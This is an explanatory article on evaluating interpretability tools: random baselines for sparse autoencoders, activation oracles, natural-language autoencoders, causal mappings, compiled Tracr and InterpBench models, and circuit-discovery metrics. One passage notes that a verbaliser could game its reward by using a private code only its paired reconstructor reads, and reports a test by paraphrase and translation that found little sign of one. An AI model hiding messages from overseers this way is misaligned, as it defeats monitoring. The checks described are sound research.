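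When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents active on every activation, whereas BatchTopK only fixes the average over a batch. The researchers suspect that TopK's stricter rule allowed fewer wrong solutions.

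They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. The features occurred independently, which is unrealistic, so the researchers also ran SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

Geometry helps explain how wrong directions can give good reconstructions. 20 random directions span a fifth of the dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, so they capture about 20% of the variance. An SAE can choose a different 20 from its 3,200 directions for each activation, so it can do much better even if none of the 3,200 is a true feature.

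Korznikov and colleagues next trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part fixed at random values. In one baseline the decoder directions never changed, and in another the encoder directions never changed. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, the results included:

| SAE | Explained variance (JumpReLU type) | RAVEL score (BatchTopK type) |
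|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In the paper's summary, baselines score 0.87 on automatic descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They score 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL's edits to city facts. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with a labelled property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Some latents will fit by chance because there are tens of thousands to choose from.

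The baseline that came closest to full training is also the least random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole. That is a lot, since a much smaller part of latent 1085's direction was enough to carry the letter S. The completely fixed decoder is a cleaner test, and the trained SAE clearly beat it in reconstruction and in RAVEL edits. Random directions still achieved roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's gain on RAVEL over an edit that changes nothing, which scores about 0.50. In sparse probing, the fixed decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70 in one setting. That score would have looked like a success on its own, so reports of SAE scores need to include these baselines.

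### How verbalisers are built

A verbaliser has far more ways to be right by accident, because it is a language model with its own knowledge. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and train it to accept activations as part of its prompt. To use the result, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Run the original model on a text and save the activations at some layer and token positions.
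2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question.
3. Add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

   h_new = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about instructions the original model received, such as what tone to use. Others ask yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. The rest ask the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations. The correct answer always comes from the text, so training directly rewards the oracle for recovering text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate, since an oracle could reconstruct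 the surrounding text and answer from that alone.

A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a description, and the reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. The quantity they minimise is the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the usual way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller.

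This objective doesn't require readable English. When both models started as plain copies of the original, training was unstable and the verbaliser produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. At that stage the pair usually explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and joint training raised this to between 60% and 80%. The verbaliser's descriptions kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings.

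The verbaliser could earn its reward by using a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code. The verbaliser could also earn its reward by copying the prompt. It did sometimes quote sentences, but descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, too few to copy many of the texts in full.

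The researchers tested the descriptions in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training, but they acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. They use the tests to compare autoencoders with each other.

Editing a description gives better evidence. In the couplet about the carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words to match. They passed the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to Claude Opus 4.6's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked only about half the time. This shows that the description corresponds to a direction that affects the output. The mention of a rabbit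 alone would not show this, because a language model summarising the prompt could also have suggested one.

Even an odd description can be hard to prove false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a description "implausible" if, for example, it mentions dogs when the text is a recipe. The post avoids the word "false" because there is still some chance that the model was representing dogs.

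### Do descriptions go beyond the prompt?

Li and colleagues tested two older kinds of verbaliser. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no special training. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the model to answer questions about activations, and activation oracles build on it. The researchers compared both methods with the same language model given only the text, using six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, such as which sport an athlete plays. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy was 64% for the text alone, 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B, it was 68%, 61% and 27%. High scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the prompt.

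They then tested whether text inversion could produce the same scores. They trained one model to reconstruct the original text from activations, then gave a second model only the reconstructed text and the question. Using a whole layer's activations, this two-step process answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LIT. It did about as well as LIT on most of the six sets.

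To find out whether verbalisers could report something that only the target model knew, the researchers invented people with a home country and favourite foods, drinks, music, sports and board games. They trained the target model on biographies and interviews about these people. In the original version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the details fit stereotypes about each name. In another version the researchers shuffled the details, and in a third they also made up the details themselves. For the question about a person's favourite board game, the results with Llama-3.1-8B were:

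| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 11% | 42% | 42% |
| Details shuffled | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Details made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's success almost disappeared once the name was no longer a clue. In the shuffled version, the verbalisers' answers matched the original stereotypes more often than they matched the details the target model had learned.

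The 27% for Patchscopes is probably luck. The method inserts the activation at every layer of the verbaliser in turn, which gives 32 answers for this model, and the scoring accepts any one of them. If each answer had a 1% chance of being right and all were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.27

There are only so many well-known board games, and the researchers also suspect that random answers often included the correct one.

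With made-up details, both verbalisers scored zero on all six attributes. LIT still scored zero after the researchers trained it on the same invented world. A linear probe was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some of the information. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it only had to choose from up to ten labels, while the verbalisers had to write out an unfamiliar word.

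Activation oracles did better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled dataset, with real foods and games, and gave the target model only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference. These oracles recovered some facts that were in neither the prompt nor their own training. They were still wrong most of the time, and because nobody had trained them to express doubt, they often answered anyway.

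The low scores may be partly due to the target models. They correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes or no. A fact from the training data is therefore a fair test of a tool only if the activation being read contains that fact.

### Labels from other tools

Good training data for verbalisers is scarce, so some researchers use other tools to produce it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe SAE latents, predict the results of activation patching, and predict how an answer changes when a hint is removed from the prompt.

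These labels differ in how far they can be trusted. A patching experiment measures what the model did, even if people misinterpret the result. A latent's description, here taken from Neuronpedia, is another model's guess. If the description is "city names" but the latent responds only to capital cities, a verbaliser that correctly writes "capital cities" may lose marks, while one that repeats the mistake gets full marks.

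The study gives a sign of this problem. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to describe its own latents, scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the Neuronpedia descriptions. On a separate score for how well a description predicts when a latent is active, the trained model's descriptions scored 45.1 and Neuronpedia's scored 43.3. The researchers attribute the model's higher score to noise in the Neuronpedia descriptions. The second score is less circular because it uses real activations, but it also depends on a simulator that the researchers trained with Neuronpedia labels.

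The paper includes a baseline that finds the most similar latent in the training set and copies its description. It scored 58.5 for agreement, so lookup alone can achieve a large part of the 76.2. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself, predicted the complete outcome of patching in 64.0% of cases, compared with 5.0% without training. Those figures are better evidence of a real skill, though predicting an experiment's result doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism behind it. The paper recommends checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

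### A flexible mapping can fit almost any algorithm

Interventions are usually stronger evidence than descriptions, but they can also succeed for the wrong reason. DAS rotates an activation, swaps some of its coordinates with those from another input, and rotates it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network φ:

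h_new = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_1), φ(h_2)))

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that if φ, the function that maps a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, can be arbitrarily complex, it can match almost any algorithm for a task to almost any network that solves the task. Two of the theorem's assumptions show how. Every input must have its own activation, so φ can identify the input and compute any variable in the algorithm. Each layer must also have at least one activation that leads to each possible output, so φ⁻¹ can choose one that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The tester can therefore credit the network with computation that φ is doing.

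The proof only shows that such a mapping exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. They used the IOI task and looked for a variable that records the order of the names. In Pythia models with random weights, the swaps produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, even though these models can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. A linear mapping approached that level only in the fully trained model.

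One reply is to limit the complexity of the mapping. If only rotations are allowed, success is better evidence about the network, but a tester may miss variables that the network encodes in some other way. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to set the limit. They point out that researchers had the same debate about probes and didn't settle it, but did develop partial remedies such as measuring how much a probe can memorise.

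Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the question to the older philosophical question of when a physical system carries out a computation. If any mapping between the system's states and the computation's states is enough, then saying that the system carries out the computation is trivial. They argue that the choice of mapping is best examined through generalisation and prediction. The experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this approach, because their mapping did poorly on test sentences with names absent from its training data.

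Simple mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can connect unrelated features of a network so that they imitate the variable a tester is looking for. With a more flexible mapping, the gender of a sentence's subject could control whether the verb was singular or plural. The network may still encode the real variable non-linearly despite such a result. A tester who needs a flexible mapping should therefore report how it performs on new inputs and on a randomised network.

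### A checklist of baselines

| Baseline | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| The same question with only the prompt, or only the transcript when an investigator uses the tool | Giving the tool credit for information anyone could read |
| Facts that only the target model has learned | Answers from the verbaliser's own knowledge |
| The same score on a model with random weights | Treating patterns in the data as something the model learned |
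| An SAE with fixed random directions | Scores that come from having a large dictionary |
| Random guesses with the same number of attempts | Luck when any one of many answers counts |
| The label of the most similar training example | Mistaking lookup for explanation |
| A measured outcome instead of another tool's label | Rewarding a mistake that both tools share |
| The same mapping on a randomised network and on new inputs | A mapping that carries out the algorithm itself |

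## What do compiled models show about a tool?

Baselines can expose a false success, but they don't establish which algorithm a network runs. We know the algorithm of a compiled model because software converts its source program directly into weights, without training.

### From program to weights

The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. For each position, "select" chooses which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions.

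Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler for this language. Their main example is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
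3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages is_x over the selected positions.

On the text "xacx", the program computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns such a program into a transformer in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations, from the tokens and positions to the output.
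2. It lists the values that each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the text are.
3. It translates each operation into a part of a transformer, using a library of hand-designed blocks. Elementwise operations become feed-forward parts, and select-aggregate operations become attention heads.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each one runs after the parts it depends on.
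5. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream and connects the parts.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The example program's residual stream has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input (mainly the token and its position), one holds is_x, and one holds frac_prevs. The first attention layer does nothing, because is_x doesn't exist yet. The first feed-forward part writes is_x. A head in the second attention layer gives a score of 100 to each selected position and 0 to the others. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so at position 3 the tokens x, a and c each get a weight of almost exactly 1/3, and the final x gets practically none. The head writes the weighted average of is_x, here 1/3, into the last dimension, which holds frac_prevs. The second feed-forward part does nothing.

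The circuit therefore runs from the token embedding through the first feed-forward part to the second attention layer, which also reads the positions, and then to the output. The tester can count a false positive if a discovery method includes the first attention layer, and a miss if it leaves out the connection from the feed-forward part to the head.

Writing RASP programs is slow, so *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 of them with their compiled networks. One program replaces each item in a list with 0 or 1, depending on whether its position is even or odd. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. They checked each program, and then its compiled network, on 1,000 inputs. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43.

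### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Most weights in a compiled model are zero. Each variable has its own dimensions throughout the network, even in layers that don't use it, whereas features in trained models seem to overlap. Compiled models usually have only one or two heads per layer, and they contain no computation left over from other tasks. Their variables also line up with the individual numbers in an activation, so a tool could succeed just by reading those numbers one at a time. Rotating the activations would remove that shortcut.

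RASP also limits which algorithms a tester can study. A RASP program produces a definite output, but many circuits in language models only make some next tokens more or less likely.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained one matrix to do this, keeping all other weights fixed, so that the smaller model would match the original at every layer. The example program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. But on a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate while its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to have switched from one dimension per target position to a single number that encoded the position, so the compiler's record no longer described how the network sorted.

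### Training a network to follow a known circuit

InterpBench, the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, starts from the same programs but trains new networks to follow them. Before training, the researchers assign each part of the compiled model to a part of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no role in the circuit.

Training then relies on swaps. Suppose the network receives "xacx", and the swap takes is_x from "aaxx". In the program, is_x changes from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 1, so the output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The network should give the same new output when the researchers swap the activation of the part assigned to is_x. Training penalises three kinds of error:

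- match: the difference between the program's output and the network's after the same variable is swapped in both
- strictness: the difference between the correct output and the network's after a swap in a part with no role
- behaviour: the difference between the correct output and the network's without any swap

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, lacked the strictness penalty, so a network could pass every swap in the circuit while parts outside the circuit also influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues added the penalty and call the result strict interchange intervention training.

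The benchmark has 85 models based on compiled programs, 59 of them from TracrBench, and one model trained on a simplified version of the name task from GPT-2 small. The original evaluation used 16 of the 85 and the name-task model. In those 16, the network matched the program on every test swap inside the circuit, and no test swap outside the circuit changed the answer.

The models are less varied than their number suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, examined 84 of the program-based models and found that 48 had the same circuits as 8 others, and that one released model was defective. They also tried to train networks for 30 more TracrBench programs, but 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. Which programs end up in such a benchmark therefore depends partly on what this kind of training can handle.

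### How realistic are these models?

Gupta and colleagues compared their InterpBench networks with compiled networks and with small transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. For the fraction-of-x program, they compared the distributions of weights in one matrix using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the ordinary transformer's weights was 6.87 for the compiled weights and 0.16 for the InterpBench weights.

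InterpBench also ran a circuit-discovery method on its own networks, compiled networks and ordinary ones, removed the parts the method rejected at various thresholds, and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the results for ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for InterpBench networks and 0.57 with those for compiled ones.

But the ordinary networks in this comparison also did only one small task, and the boundary of a circuit can be much less distinct in a language model. In InterpBench's name model, swapping the activation of a part in the circuit changed the answer at least 48% of the time, and swapping one outside it almost never did. In GPT-2 small, swapping a part of the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, and swapping other parts changed it 0.9% of the time. These figures leave out the first feed-forward part, which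 affects nearly every answer but has no clear place in the published circuit. Some parts outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. A method's success on InterpBench therefore does not establish that it can find a circuit whose boundary is this unclear.

The known answer in InterpBench isn't perfect either. Replacing all the parts outside the circuit with their average activations at once left accuracy between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks. In the fraction-of-x model, no output stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. This doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong, because large replacements can push any network into states it never normally reaches. But those 16 models were trained on swaps of one outside part at a time, so several outside parts could still affect the output together. The models added later were trained on swaps of many outside parts at once.

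### How discovery methods scored

The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the importance of a connection:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and drops it if the output barely changes.
- Exact edge patching measures the effect of patching each connection separately.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once from a gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each activation.
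- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several steps between the original input and the altered one, because the slope can change along the way.
- Mask learning trains a switch for each part or connection, aiming to preserve the output with as few switched on as possible. Subnetwork probing is one example.

In EAP, the estimated effect of the connection from part u to part v is

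effect ≈ (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a′_u are the outputs of u on the original and altered inputs, a_v is the input to v, and m measures the model's preference for the right answer.

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by edge AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance is 0.5. On the 16 main models, a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from ordinary EAP 91% of the time. ACDC also scored higher than subnetwork probing, although the two had scored about the same in earlier tests against circuits found by hand. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant.

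The choice between those two also depends on how the tester calculates the score. When Tan and colleagues reran the methods on 16 models, EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC using ten fixed circuit sizes, while ACDC had the highest using every available threshold.

AUROC can also look better than the circuit itself. In these 16 models, the median circuit contained 5.7% of the connections. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, 57 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks 47 wrong ones first and then all 57 right ones. Its AUROC is

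1 − 47/943 ≈ 0.95

but only 10 of its top 57 connections are right. Tan and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their own method, which learns from the known circuits of some models to predict those of others. Its median AUROC was 0.946. When they limited its circuits to the size of the true ones, a median of 53% of the chosen connections were correct, and the circuits contained a median of 46% of the true connections.

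When the circuit is known, a tester can also see which kind of error a tool makes more often. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), missed connections made up 72% of EAP's errors on 16 InterpBench models and 75% of EAP-IG's, so missing parts are a bigger concern than extra ones when using these methods on those models. A faithfulness score on an ordinary model can't separate the two kinds of error as cleanly, because a circuit may work well because the method included too much.

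### The same methods on ordinary models

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, allows a direct comparison because its circuit track tests the same methods on ordinary language models and on a six-layer model with a known circuit. The researchers used InterpBench's approach to train the six-layer model to do the name task with that circuit.

For the ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, the benchmark uses faithfulness:

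f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m(C) is the preference for the right answer when only circuit C works normally, m(N) is the full model's preference, and m(∅) is the preference with every part replaced. If f is 1, the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. The researchers compute f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and combine the results in two ways:

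CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where k is the share of connections in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far they are from behaving like the full model, so 0 is best. If a circuit leaves out parts that argue against the right answer, f can exceed 1. This raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that a rival method's higher CPR came mostly from this kind of overshoot. Summed over 12 combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for the paper's own method and 1.0 for the rival.

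The table compares the ranking on the known circuit with results for the name task on four ordinary models. For EAP, it also shows what replaced the original activations during the search.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC | GPT-2 small: CPR | GPT-2 small: CMD | Qwen-2.5: CMD | Gemma-2: CMD | Llama-3.1: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
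| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned activations | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Mask learning | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP, activations from an altered prompt | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, steps between input embeddings | 0.71 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
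| Neuron attribution patching with IG | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Neuron attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

Higher AUROC and CPR scores are better. Each ranking places EAP-IG with steps between activations among the best methods, and places methods that score single neurons below most methods that score connections.

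In other cases, results on the known circuit and on ordinary models differ a lot. Exact edge patching is the best method on GPT-2 small by both measures, but it does worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors instead of intervening on the model, ties on the known circuit with the version of EAP-IG that did best overall on ordinary models. But on the name task in Llama-3.1, information flow routes has a CMD score of 0.83 and that version of EAP-IG has 0.01, where lower is better. A tester using only the known circuit would have had no reason to prefer EAP-IG.

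Results also vary between the ordinary models. Exact edge patching did poorly on Qwen-2.5, as it did on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method. They also point out that the method tests each connection separately, so it can miss parts that compensate for each other when one is removed.

### Does the model or the measure cause the disagreement?

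The comparison changes both the model and the metric. The known-circuit model has only an AUROC score, while the ordinary models have only CPR and CMD scores. A method could therefore change rank because trained language models differ from the known-circuit model, or because finding the right connections is different from preserving behaviour.

The measure seems to explain at least part of it. Tan and colleagues calculated both kinds of score on the same known-circuit models. Their own method identified the true connections about as well as the edge version of subnetwork probing and better than the version for whole parts, but both versions preserved the model's behaviour better than it did.

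CMD also favours methods that resemble the scoring procedure. To compute it, MIB replaces activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt. On GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the same kind of replacement during its search, and 0.29 when it used average activations instead. On the model with the known circuit, the version with averages had a slightly higher AUROC. AUROC compares connections with a fixed list, so a method can't gain by using the same kind of replacement as the scoring procedure.

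The comparison includes only one known-circuit model, so even a precise rank correlation would be weak evidence about compiled models in general. Calculating CPR and CMD for that model too would be more useful. If exact edge patching did well on these measures, the choice of measure would explain its change in rank. If it still did badly, the model would be the more likely cause.

### Is a compiled model a minimum bar?

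The main argument for these tests is that they should be easy. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, though the reverse may not hold. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

Lindner and colleagues also call compiled models a minimum bar, but add that some methods might depend on properties that only real models have. InterpBench may contain an example. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap. The small gradients could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing, which depend on gradients, did poorly. In that case, the low scores would partly reflect how the researchers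 made the networks, and the same methods could work better on a language model.

When a method fails on a compiled model, the tester should look for the cause before rejecting the method. If the method reports a connection through a layer that does nothing, such as the first attention layer in the fraction-of-x program, it has clearly made an error. But if its gradients have almost vanished, the tester should first check whether they also vanish in the models the method is meant for.

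A tool that succeeds on a compiled model may still fail on a language model, where a circuit has much weaker effects and many other computations around it. Compiled models also have too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs, so Gupta and colleagues didn't include any.

Researchers have mostly compared newer discovery methods on ordinary models. Arad and colleagues report eight new methods in the 2025 competition on MIB's circuit track. One averages the scores of four older methods and raised CPR on GPT-2 small to 2.43. Another drops connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data, and it did especially well on CMD. None of the reported entries has a score on the known-circuit model, so it isn't clear whether they find more of the right connections or only circuits that behave more like the full model.

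## What do planted features show about a tool?

Compiled models are unsuitable for testing SAEs, so researchers plant features in synthetic activations and check whether an SAE recovers them and detects when each one is active. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, planted 3,200 random directions.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than an activation has numbers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and three features have directions 120 degrees apart:

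f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.50, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.50, −0.87)

To read a feature, a network can multiply the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, add up the results and set a negative total to zero:

| Features present | Activation | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Reading of f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

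A feature can be read perfectly when it is present alone. When two are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely coincide. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of cases, compared with half of all cases if each is present half the time.

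Superposition also makes features hard to recover. An SAE could learn a latent with the direction (0.50, 0.87), which isn't one of the three features but would reconstruct f₁ and f₂ together without error, using one active latent instead of two.

Real activations can hold far more features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if features are sparse enough, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, and later layers can still read them easily.

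Elhage and colleagues (2022) introduced toy models of superposition and popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. SAEs rest on this idea, so researchers usually test them on data built to satisfy it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that nearly all work on new SAE designs includes such a test. Many of these tests have fewer than ten features (the toy model of absorption has four), and each paper builds its own, so their results are hard to compare.

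### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

SynthSAEBench is a larger, standard version. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and generates activations as follows:

1. It draws a random direction for each feature and adjusts the directions to reduce their overlap. Even then, a feature has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the feature it overlaps most.
2. For each activation, it draws a random number for every feature. The feature is present if its number passes a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The most common feature has a base frequency of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
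3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees with three levels below the root. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent, "dog", is present, and at most one child of the same parent can be present at a time.
4. It draws a strength for each feature that is present and adds up the directions, scaled by their strengths, plus a constant vector.

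An activation contains 34 features on average. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score recovery of the true features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the directions match as well as possible, then averages the cosine similarities. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. A latent that has nearly the right direction but activates at the wrong times raises MCC and lowers F1.

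They trained SAEs of five designs, and the results matched several known behaviours of SAEs on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although their reconstructions were poor. In this design, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 512 and the first 2,048, which encourages general features to come first.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs did the opposite, with the best reconstructions and poor recovery.
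- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs did about equally well.
- SAEs with more active latents missed fewer features but raised more false alarms, as in the first-letter test.
- Probes trained on the labels did better than any SAE. Their average F1 was 0.97, and the best SAE reached about 0.88.

The researchers call the benchmark a lower bound because an SAE design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. They also argue that SAEs could fail on language models even if the linear representation hypothesis is true, since they fail on this benchmark, where it holds. That is a fair point, but language models could still depart from the hypothesis and make the problem worse.

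The benchmark may be harder than a large language model in one respect, because its features may overlap more. The overlap between random directions is roughly proportional to √(ln N / D), where N is the number of features and D the number of dimensions, so extra dimensions reduce it much faster than extra features increase it. The researchers estimate that a billion features would cause an overlap of about 0.15 in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. With 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion features would overlap less than that. A design that fails on the benchmark because of overlap might therefore do better on a larger model.

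### Better reconstructions from the wrong directions

A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and then looks for the best match to the remainder:

r_next = r − (w·r)·w

where r is the current remainder and w is the chosen direction, with length 1. Most other SAEs choose all their latents at once from the original activation.

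To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well but recovers so little, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso held the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and this worsened the reconstructions of all the other designs. Matching Pursuit instead explained more of the variance, while its MCC and F1 scores fell. The researchers conclude that it was fitting the accidental overlaps between features.

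The three-feature example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose an SAE already has the three true directions and receives (0.50, 0.87). Its first step subtracts 0.5·f₁ and its second subtracts 0.75·f₂, which leaves 19% of the activation's squared length unexplained. A latent halfway between f₁ and f₂ would explain the whole activation in one step, so training can favour a mixture over the true features.

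Researchers already knew that Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but scored poorly on benchmarks when used on language models. They needed planted features to test an explanation for this, because nobody can change the overlap between features in a language model or check the SAE's directions against the true ones.

### Which benchmark scores track recovery?

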